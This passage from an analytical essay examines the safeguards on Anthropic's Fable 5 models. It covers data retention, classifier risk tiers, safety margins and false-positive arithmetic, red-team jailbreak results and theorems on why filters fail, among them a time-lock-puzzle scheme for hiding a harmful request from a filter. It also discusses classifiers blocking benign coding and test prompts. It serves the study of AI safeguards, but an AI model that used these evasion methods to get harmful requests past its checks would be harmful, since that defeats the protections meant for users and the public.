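The rule was also unpopular with customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned businesses that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated, with no way to opt out. According to Willing, Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, while banks, healthcare providers and law firms found that storing confidential data with Anthropic would conflict with their privacy obligations.

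Anthropic changed course at the beginning of September, when it announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* a system that would store the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer, starting later in the fall. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention. Classifiers can still check their requests as they arrive, but Anthropic has no 30-day record to search for patterns.

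Anthropic's new system will send automated warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic will read them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. That should work well against someone using a company's stolen credentials, since the company wants to stop the thief. It would work badly if the people misusing the model also ran the company's security team.

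According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system in August that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers. The signal would alert OpenAI to possible misuse, but the company would have less evidence for deciding whether the warning was correct.

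### Which cybersecurity requests should be blocked

All of these layers depend on a decision about what counts as misuse. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for Fable 5's classifiers:

| Category | Two examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defenses; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
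| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging a program; analyzing security logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

Prohibited tasks generally help attackers far more than defenders. However, defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading antivirus software, to test their own systems. Anthropic still blocks these techniques because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

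High-risk dual-use work is legitimate or criminal depending on who does it and whether they have permission. A consultant under contract and a criminal with a stolen password could send Fable 5 the same request. The classifiers can't reliably tell them apart, so Anthropic blocks both and recommends that professionals apply for Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program.

Work on software vulnerabilities spans several risk categories. Fixing a flaw that is already known is benign. Finding a flaw that other models or tools can also find is low-risk dual use, and Anthropic wants to allow much of that because defenders need it. Finding a flaw that other widely available models would miss is high-risk dual use. Writing an exploit for a flaw is also high risk, even if the flaw is easy to find.

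A user can ask for any of the first three with nearly the same sentence. "Check this file for security problems" is low risk if the file contains a common mistake and high risk if it contains a subtle flaw that only a Mythos-class model could detect. Nobody knows which it is until the model has checked the file. The boundary between low and high risk also moves, because within a few months several other models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable 5 can find today.

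### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking some requests that it believes are probably harmless. If all requests were arranged on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, the classifier's boundary would sit somewhere on that line, and the model would answer only the requests on the harmless side. Anthropic sets the boundary some way before the point where harmful requests begin, because if it were right at that point, a small error would let a harmful request through. The gap between the boundary and that point is the safety margin.

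Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With a wider margin, a safeguard blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a small increase in the false positive rate can affect many people.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though it classifies 99% of all requests correctly.

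A stricter classifier might catch 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would stop 99.9 harmful requests, 0.9 more than before. It would also block about 50,000 harmless requests, 40,000 more than before. That is about 44,000 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful request stopped.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra harmful request would have done. If each false positive wastes a minute, 40,000 of them waste about 670 hours. That might be worth it to prevent a ransomware attack on a hospital, but not to stop someone from scanning a website with a tool anyone can download. The stricter classifier also does better against persistent attackers. If attempts are independent, as assumed before, 100 tries would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, rather than 63%.

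Handing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes each false positive less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the margin by arguing that the public was never going to get Mythos without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 4.8 some of the time was using it all of the time. That is a good answer to users who feel worse off than before the launch, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the right width for the margin, which users can't adjust themselves.

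### Measured false positives

The published figures don't give a rate that could replace the invented one. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it sets an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. The figure covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity. Since a session can contain many requests, the share of individual requests that Fable 5 blocks could be much lower than 5%.

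In the system card's tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects without standing instructions, and 0.49% with the instructions used on Anthropic's website. These rates are a poor guide to how often the cybersecurity classifiers interrupt a programmer, because the prompts came from the same 16 general policy areas as the harmful ones. The test also may not have counted a blocked prompt as a refusal if Opus 4.8 answered it.

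How often safeguards block ordinary questions can vary greatly by subject. In an informal test published on the website seconds0, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The biology result was expected, because Anthropic had said at launch that it would send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It later narrowed the classifier that did this, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The computer security result may not carry over to work on code, which is very different from answering exam questions.

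Fable 5.1 appears to be less disruptive. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. In the invented example, that would reduce the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests to 4,000, but the real number depends on the starting rate, which can't be worked out from the percentage. Anthropic says in the new model's system card that it still uses a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and that the classifiers trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, another of its models. The card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose might not count.

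### Where jailbreaks land

The safety margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifier's boundary but only into the margin, where the help the user receives is probably harmless. Without a margin, the same jailbreak might have reached something dangerous. At the end of June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including the Amazon technique that its new classifier blocks.

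A wide margin will also make minor jailbreaks more common. Forrester predicted that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for getting around its fallbacks. Many people on those teams would be trying to do their jobs. A developer that blocks many harmless requests gives them more restrictions to work around, so it may end up with more reported jailbreaks than a less cautious competitor whose model answers those requests. A count of unpatched jailbreaks would then make the more cautious developer look worse.

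A narrow harmful jailbreak goes beyond the margin and unlocks a specific dangerous task. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox vulnerability while it ran with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The method needed custom software and repeated attempts, and the testers spent five days adapting it to the version of the safeguards used at launch. They also got past the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those methods didn't work on other tasks. Anthropic considers most jailbreaks of this kind to be of low to moderate severity, because an attacker needs a new one for each task.

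A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer the full range of harmful requests its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found one for Fable 5. The closest known attempt came from the UK's AI Security Institute. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. The jailbreak worked on more than one task, but it couldn't reliably produce a complete attack. The institute was still working on it when Fable 5 was released, and it cautioned against using the time taken to compare the strength of Fable 5's safeguards with those on other models.

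If someone finds a universal jailbreak, the classifiers will offer little protection against that person. Anthropic's stated aim is to make such jailbreaks slow and resource-intensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. That approach depends mostly on monitoring, which Anthropic has temporarily given up for customers with zero data retention.

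## Whether safeguards can be made perfect

Anthropic wants universal jailbreaks to be slow and expensive to find, which is a more modest goal than perfection. But people who ask whether safeguards can be perfect don't all mean the same thing. They might want a safeguard to be:

- unbreakable, meaning that no jailbreak exists
- fully patched, meaning that nobody knows of a jailbreak that still works
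- too costly to break, meaning that a jailbreak may exist but finding it would cost more than an attacker would pay

Unlike an unbreakable safeguard, which stays unbreakable until someone changes the system, a fully patched safeguard can stop being fully patched as soon as someone discovers a new jailbreak. It also matters who knows about the jailbreak, because a developer can patch every one it has heard of and still miss one that a criminal is keeping secret.

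Whether a safeguard is too costly to break depends on how much the attacker expects to gain. If finding a jailbreak takes $50,000 of expert work, that would deter a thief who hopes to make $10,000, but not a gang that expects to make $1 million. A universal jailbreak used against 100 companies would cost the gang only $500 per attack, compared with the full $50,000 if it needed a new narrow jailbreak for each company.

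Each standard could apply to all jailbreaks or only to dangerous ones. If it applies to all of them, Fable 5 is clearly not unbreakable, since Anthropic accepts that Amazon's technique got past a safeguard. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. It also suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible", which leaves open whether better methods could achieve it. By June 30, it called full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. Several researchers have tried to settle whether it is possible with mathematical proofs.

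### Why safety training leaves jailbreaks behind

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) studied models whose only safeguard is their training. They divide a prompt into a concept (the information the user wants) and a query (the wording around it). An attacker can change the query but not the concept.

Their proof relies on two main assumptions. The first is that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. The second is that an attacker can find wording that shifts the model's answer probabilities toward harmful answers by up to a distance ε.

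Each possible set of answer probabilities can be treated as a point in a space. A point is in the harmful zone if the combined probability of the harmful answers reaches a small threshold. Su and colleagues argue that a dangerous question has far more possible harmful answers than safe ones that people could write for training. The harmful zone therefore fills most of the space, and much of the rest is within a small distance of it. Training may move a model out of the harmful zone, but the model will probably still be close enough for a reworded prompt to push it back in.

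The theorem says that the attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak is at least

1 − γ × (1 − Φ)

Here Φ is the estimated fraction of the space that is harmful or within ε of being harmful. The factor γ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the safest part of the space, compared with spreading them evenly. If Φ is 0.99 and γ is 5, the attacker's chance is at least 95%. If Φ is still 0.99 but γ is 100 or more, the formula gives zero or less, so it sets no useful minimum for the attacker's chance.

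Good safety training should make γ large, so the theorem might not apply if the training works extremely well. Su and colleagues consider this unrealistic because there are so many harmful answers, which brings Φ close to 1. But the theorem doesn't give a value of γ for any real model.

It also leaves out most of the protection around a product like Fable 5, such as classifiers and account bans, and Su and colleagues say it may not fully account for multi-turn conversations. It also sets a low bar for a successful jailbreak, because an attacker who only just reaches the threshold needs an average of 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. If p is 0.001, that means 1,000 attempts. If the developer banned the account after 20 attempts, the attacker would have about a 2% chance of getting a harmful answer from it.

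Su and colleagues used their analysis to modify a common safety training method, and the average success rate of the attacks in one benchmark fell from 42% to 37%. An attacker would need more attempts against the modified model, but the model is still far from unbreakable.

### Why a filter can miss a harmful request

A developer can add a classifier to catch what training misses. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), a short, self-described work in progress, claims that there will always be some models for which no classifier can be arbitrarily accurate. The proof starts with the most powerful model that can still be jailbroken, where "power" includes safety as well as accuracy. If that model had an accurate classifier, a developer could combine the two into an even more powerful model, contradicting the assumption that the original was the most powerful.

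This proof has a gap. If the classifier were perfect, nobody could jailbreak the combined model, so it would no longer be one of the jailbreakable models, among which the original was supposed to be the most powerful. If the classifier were very good but imperfect, the contradiction might only mean that there is no most powerful jailbreakable model, because a developer can always improve one a little. Either way, we can't conclude anything from the proof about the classifiers on a particular product.

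The paper's other theorem, that a weaker model can't detect every jailbreak of a stronger one, is more convincing. For example, a classifier that can't read Tamil can't reliably recognize a harmful request in Tamil, even though the model it protects may understand the request.

Rao and colleagues illustrated this by giving three language models three jailbreaks translated into Tamil, then asking each model to judge all nine responses. GPT-4o, the strongest, correctly judged all six responses from the weaker models but only one of its own three. Llama-2, which is weak in Tamil, misjudged all nine. The experiment is too small to give reliable rates, but it suggests that even a classifier as strong as the model it guards can miss jailbreaks.

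This is a real concern for developers, who usually want classifiers that are smaller and cheaper than the main model. However, a classifier can block every request it can't understand, although this produces more false positives.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, an attacker can write harmful prompts that no filter of a certain kind can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof covers filters that check prompts before they reach the model, have much less computing time than the model, and let ordinary prompts through. The designers can try out prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter can't see the model's internal workings when it is in use.

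The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve. To create one, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers to get a number n. The solver must square another number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n. The maker can use the two primes as a shortcut, but cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so adding more computers doesn't help. If t is one million, a model that can run a million steps will solve the puzzle, but a filter that can run only a thousand will not.

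In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The result looks like a string of random digits. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so the attacker has one write a prompt using the encrypted digits to make those choices. The finished prompt looks like any other. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't detect the request.

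This works only if the target model automatically looks for hidden digits, and Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived. An ordinary model would need instructions to decode the message, and a filter might detect those. But they argue that cryptographic flaws that first seemed artificial have often led to real attacks. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical edge case.

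The theorem also doesn't cover filters that have access to the model's internals. Fable 5's probe has this access, so it might detect the harmful request after the model decodes it. And because the model answers in ordinary readable text, a classifier that checks outputs could still block the answer.

Ball and colleagues also prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In this case, whether the output is harmful depends on information hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve. Neither the model nor the filter can tell whether the output is harmful, because only the outside world determines that.

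The theorem doesn't describe most exploits well, because an attacker has to be able to run an exploit, and a developer could often run it too, in an isolated test environment. The theorem is closer to describing dual use, where the harm depends on who runs a script and with whose permission. A filter can't determine that from the script, no matter how much computing power it has.

Two further theorems cover filters with far more computing time, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker encrypts the request with a public key, and only the model can decrypt it. These results would matter if someone had deliberately built a backdoor into a model, but they are little evidence about whether an outsider can jailbreak a model whose developer is trying to stop them.

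Ball and colleagues conclude that filters can't guarantee safety without access to the model's internals. That is a reason to use several kinds of safeguard, as Anthropic does. None of the three papers analyzes a developer that also stores conversations, takes longer to review them than a live filter can, and bans accounts. The papers make an unbreakable safeguard seem unlikely, but they don't prove that Fable 5 has a universal jailbreak.

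### Why testing can't prove that no jailbreak exists

Testing can't prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, no matter how many attacks fail, though a single successful attack proves that it is breakable. Suppose testers draw 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection and all of them fail. If 0.3% of the attacks in the collection worked, all 1,000 would fail only about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate for the collection is below about 0.3%.

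A success rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 successes in a million attempts. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a success. More testing can keep lowering the limit, but never to zero.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones in the collection. Real attackers study how a safeguard responds, drop what fails and improve what nearly works, rather than choosing attacks at random. Even if a thousand attacks using old techniques fail, that is very little evidence that a new technique would fail too.

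A test with no successful attacks does not prove that a model's safeguards are perfect. According to Anthropic, the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, with an automated attacker that tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful questions and failed on every one. If the questions were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the attacker's success rate would be about 3%. That limit would apply only to similar questions and to this attacker.

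Different testers can also get very different results. In a private competition that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic, participants submitted 2,000 attacks on Fable 5 and none succeeded. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found its jailbreak for single questions within hours. The competition required participants to complete a whole task, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, the 2,000 failures alone would have given no reason to expect the institute's quick progress.

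### How well Fable 5's safeguards have held up

Failed attacks are more useful as evidence of how hard a safeguard is to break. For the tests of Fable 5, Anthropic created realistic tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. If testers couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards had probably stopped them, since the model itself was capable enough.

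Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. The table shows results from the system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Target | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one simpler task |
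| Gray Swan private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions and sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable complete attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days trying one known technique | No universal jailbreak; some single answers and limited progress on longer tasks |
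| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No help with single harmful requests |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |

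Anthropic published all these results, and it rewarded or hired many of the testers. The UK institute's results are the best independent evidence in the table, because the institute is a government body with no model to sell and the system card quotes its findings directly. They are also less favorable to Anthropic than most of the other results.

In some ways, the competitions were harder than a real attack would be. Participants couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, so they couldn't use highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic says the private competition was short and its identity checks kept the number of attempts down.

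Anthropic tested its models with an automated attacker that could go back after being blocked. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, and it did far worse on Fable 5 than on either Opus 4.7 or the newer Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it used the same attacker on each model, so the large drop is good evidence that the safeguards had improved.

The improvement doesn't seem to have continued with the next release. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 "comparably robust" to Fable 5 on a revised version of the test, but the underlying model had become more dangerous. Without the added safeguards, it produced working exploits in 98% of trials on a set of Firefox vulnerabilities, up from 88% for the previous model. An attacker who puts the same effort into a jailbreak may now get more useful help.

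Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a jailbreak. The testers reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its rules allowed all 11, because in one the model had only found and repaired a vulnerability, and in the other 10 the testers had made only defensive or educational requests. Four of those 10 sessions eventually led to a working exploit, but a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, an attacker would gain little from using it, but the system card doesn't report a test of this.

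VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that someone using the name Pliny posted what they said was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The article distinguishes between persuading a model to drop a refusal and defeating the separate classifier that checks its work, but it doesn't independently establish which of these Pliny achieved.

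On September 1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. That claim is narrower than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, the rating also depends on how easily attackers can find a jailbreak and turn it into an attack, so a universal jailbreak that took months of specialist work might not be rated critical.

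### What a developer could achieve

No developer can show that its safeguards are unbreakable. If regulators required such proof before release, only models that refused almost everything could pass. Even a classifier that enforced Anthropic's rules perfectly would allow the kind of requests Trajectory Labs made, because the rules permit them. To prevent every possible contribution to an attack, Anthropic would have to forbid much ordinary programming.

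A developer could keep its safeguards fully patched for short periods. Rao and colleagues are optimistic about this, writing that preventing an attack is "not difficult" once its strategy is known. They recommend that researchers look for new attacks and patch them before malicious users find them. Anthropic says that in the most serious cases, when a universal jailbreak becomes public, it will move quickly to make its defenses robust to all known attacks.

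But Fable 5 didn't meet this standard even on the day of its release, because Anthropic already knew about the UK institute's jailbreak. Releasing the model anyway may have been reasonable, given the jailbreak's limits, but it means Anthropic was already judging known jailbreaks by how much harm they could do.

Making safeguards too much work to break is the most realistic of the three goals, and testers can at least estimate the work required. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That would stop most casual attackers, but a government or a successful ransomware gang could pay for several days of expert work.

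Monitoring can make a jailbreak much less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a gang spent $50,000 on a universal jailbreak and used it against 100 companies, or $500 per attack. If the developer detected the jailbreak and blocked it after two attacks, the cost would rise to $25,000 per attack. The gang would have less time to profit from breaking the classifiers, even though they would be no harder to break.

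Safeguards can also suddenly become easier to break. If the first person to find a jailbreak publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer responds. Attackers can automate more of the search for jailbreaks as AI models improve. Tests run before a model's release may therefore overestimate how hard it will be to break the same safeguards a few months later.

For these reasons, security experts often see safeguards as a way to delay attackers. Rao and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary computer security, where defenses can't protect against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their software before attackers get equally capable tools. If Schneier is right that open-source models are less than a year behind the leading ones, Fable 5's safeguards would need to hold for months to keep most of their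 value, but the UK institute made significant progress against them in about two days.

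## What it takes to patch a model after release

Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks while Anthropic patched one narrow jailbreak. Some of that time went to government review rather than engineering, since government testers reportedly rejected the first patch. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

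Suppose a company's file server lets strangers read customers' files because a programmer forgot to check who is asking. Someone reports the flaw, a programmer adds the check, and the company sends out an update. Repairing a jailbreak involves similar steps, but the results are less certain than with ordinary software.

### From a report to a new classifier

The developer first needs a report it can act on. For the file server, the report would include the request that exposes the files and the program's version, and for a jailbreak, the exact prompts, the model version, any software that sent the prompts, and the number of attempts. Anthropic seems to have had much less than this at first. CNAS notes that the company said the jailbreak was supported only by "verbal evidence", which engineers can't rerun.

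Next, the developer tries to reproduce the flaw. The file server will usually expose the files every time it gets the bad request. A language model's output is partly random, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If it works once in 20 attempts on average, a developer who tries it 10 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work. The developer needs many trials to measure the success rate, which it needs later to judge whether the repair worked.

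The developer then judges whether the technique got the model to do something the developer meant to block, and how much harm could follow. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected Pliny's public claim at this step. Anthropic accepted that Amazon's technique had got past a safeguard and, although it judged the result to be within the safety margin, it fixed the safeguard anyway.

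Anthropic has said little about how it trained the new cybersecurity classifier, but in August it explained how it had updated the biology classifier on Fable 5. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what content to allow or block, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then used the rules to create new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests. The work took several weeks. The June repair presumably used a similar method, although it was meant to block more requests and the biology update was meant to block fewer.

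The training data for the June repair probably included many versions of Amazon's request, labeled "block", and ordinary coding requests, labeled "allow". A classifier learns an approximate boundary between the two groups, and CNAS points out that no model generalizes perfectly from its training data. Adding examples of one jailbreak can therefore change how the classifier treats requests that nobody had in mind. A programmer who adds the missing check to the file server can also break something, but can read the changed lines and trace what depends on them. A classifier's developers can't do this with its parameters, which are just numbers.

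### Testing the repair and putting it into use

The developer measures how a repair affects users by running the new classifier on ordinary requests and counting how many more it blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that more routine coding and debugging requests were blocked but gave no figure. Fable 5 was already interrupting some of this work before the repair. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Without comparable figures from before and after the repair, outsiders can't tell how much of the later disruption it caused.

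On June 10, the day before Amazon called officials, an Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats". The spokesperson was discussing a different set of Fable 5 safeguards.

Deployment is easier for a hosted model than for most software. The maker of the file server has to get every customer to install the update, and some will leave the old version running for months. Anthropic can change the classifier for all Fable 5 users without asking them to do anything. It can also act before a full repair is ready, and says it will start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the company had earlier sent certain risky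 prompts to a weaker model as a stopgap. Jacobs may mean the handover to Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had used since its launch.

An outsider should then check the repair. Anyone with a copy of the file server can install the update and repeat the request that used to expose the files. Checking a model is harder because people who try to get harmful answers from it are usually breaking the developer's rules. CAISI had permission to try, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the old and the new safeguards.

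CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, doesn't appear to have published its own account. CAISI's news page lists evaluations of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4, but no report on Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's approval shows that officials were willing to let the model return, but outsiders can't tell from it what block rate CAISI measured or whether its researchers tried variations on Amazon's prompts.

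Variations matter because a jailbreak that barely works can be developed into a better one. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had previously tested Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary arrangements, which UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. According to Anthropic, they built an automated system that improved a less effective jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. With the file server, by contrast, an attacker might find another missing check elsewhere, but rewording the old request won't get past the new check.

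Anthropic therefore probably has more work to do on this flaw. Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to the BBC, as quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. It also reportedly agreed to notify the government of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

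### What a 99% block rate leaves open

Once the file server has the missing check, it should refuse every unauthorized user. Anthropic claims only a block rate of over 99%. At 99%, as in the earlier best-of-N example, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Bans can reduce that chance sharply. If Anthropic closed an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of success before losing the account. But an attacker with 20 accounts could still make 100 attempts, which brings the chance back to 63%, so bans help only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. Anthropic would also ban some programmers whose harmless requests the classifier had blocked five times.

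Monitoring can work even without a fixed limit on attempts. Suppose that after each blocked attempt, Anthropic has a 5% chance of noticing the attacker and cutting off all of their accounts. The attacker's chance of succeeding first is then about 17%, no matter how many attempts they are willing to make.

The calculation also changes if attempts tend to fail together. Suppose the classifier always blocks the technique on 90% of programs, but on the other 10% each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through. The average success rate is still 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one particular program now has about a 10% chance of success rather than 63%, because on most programs no number of attempts will work. But an attacker who doesn't care which program they attack can try different ones until the technique works, then use it repeatedly on that program.

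Anthropic hasn't said which of these cases is closer to the truth. Its 99% figure could come from running the same prompts many times, or from testing many different wordings on many different programs. The second would be much better evidence that the repair will hold up against someone trying to get around it.

Anthropic says that responses that get past the classifier may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If the classifier blocks 99% of attempts and an attack needs three separate successes, the chance of getting them in 100 independent attempts is about 8%. A developer can reasonably call a jailbreak patched at 99% if the remaining responses are harmless, but that rate is far too low if a single response could cause a disaster.

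### Whether the repair weakens defensive work

Moussouris had said in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior. Her reason, she wrote for Luta Security, was that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests.

Anthropic's figures contradict her if fixing the behavior means stopping the reported technique, but the extra blocked coding requests support her if a fix has to stop attackers without hindering defenders. Anthropic classes debugging as benign, so those blocks are mistakes even by its own standards. The disagreement is over whether a classifier can stop the technique without making such mistakes.

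Moussouris responded to the repair on July 2 in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She wrote that the repair had slowed defenders, as she had warned, but Fable 5 had been back for only a day, and her main evidence was Anthropic's admission. Her stronger point was that most organizations that need help will never qualify for Mythos, the less restricted model, so a small hospital can't avoid the classifiers by switching to it.

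Her July post was also more moderate than her June one. She wrote that "not all guardrails need to go", only those most likely to interrupt defenders and drive up computing costs. That position would allow a classifier that blocks ransomware, but it is less clear whether it would allow one that sometimes blocks code repair.

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked and handed to Opus 4.8, how much a defender loses depends on what Opus 4.8 can do with it. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities in Amazon's sample as Fable 5. If so, neither a defender nor an attacker working on that code would lose much from the handover, and patching the model would have prevented almost nothing. If only Fable 5 can find a subtle flaw, the block would stop an attacker but also leave the defender's software unfixed. Moussouris is right that a classifier can't easily tell attackers from defenders,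 which is why Anthropic has a separate access program for defenders.

Later updates suggest that developers can reduce the side effects of a hurried repair. In Anthropic's own tests, its August update cut the number of biology-related requests that fell back to a weaker model by about 85%. But most of the improvement came on everyday health and education questions. Those are easier to distinguish from weapons work than code repair is from a search for vulnerabilities. Requests involving professional research in fields such as virology still fall back to a weaker model.

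On September 1, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had "at launch", before the June repair made the classifiers stricter. If that is right, Anthropic has more than reversed the overall increase in false positives. This fits *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, in which Osmani, who used the model for several weeks, called the friction a solvable early problem. However, false positives can fall because a classifier has become more precise or because its developer has loosened it. To tell which happened, we would also need to know how often Fable 5.1 blocks Amazon's technique.

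### How outsiders report jailbreaks

Most developers make it hard for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both dealt with this, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting one. Barton-Cooper has reported a jailbreak to several companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release.

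Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The company then grades their work against criteria they can't see, and they need its permission to publish, even after it has fixed the flaw. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a test version of its most advanced model with the same classifiers that customers face. It announced an earlier bounty with rewards of up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

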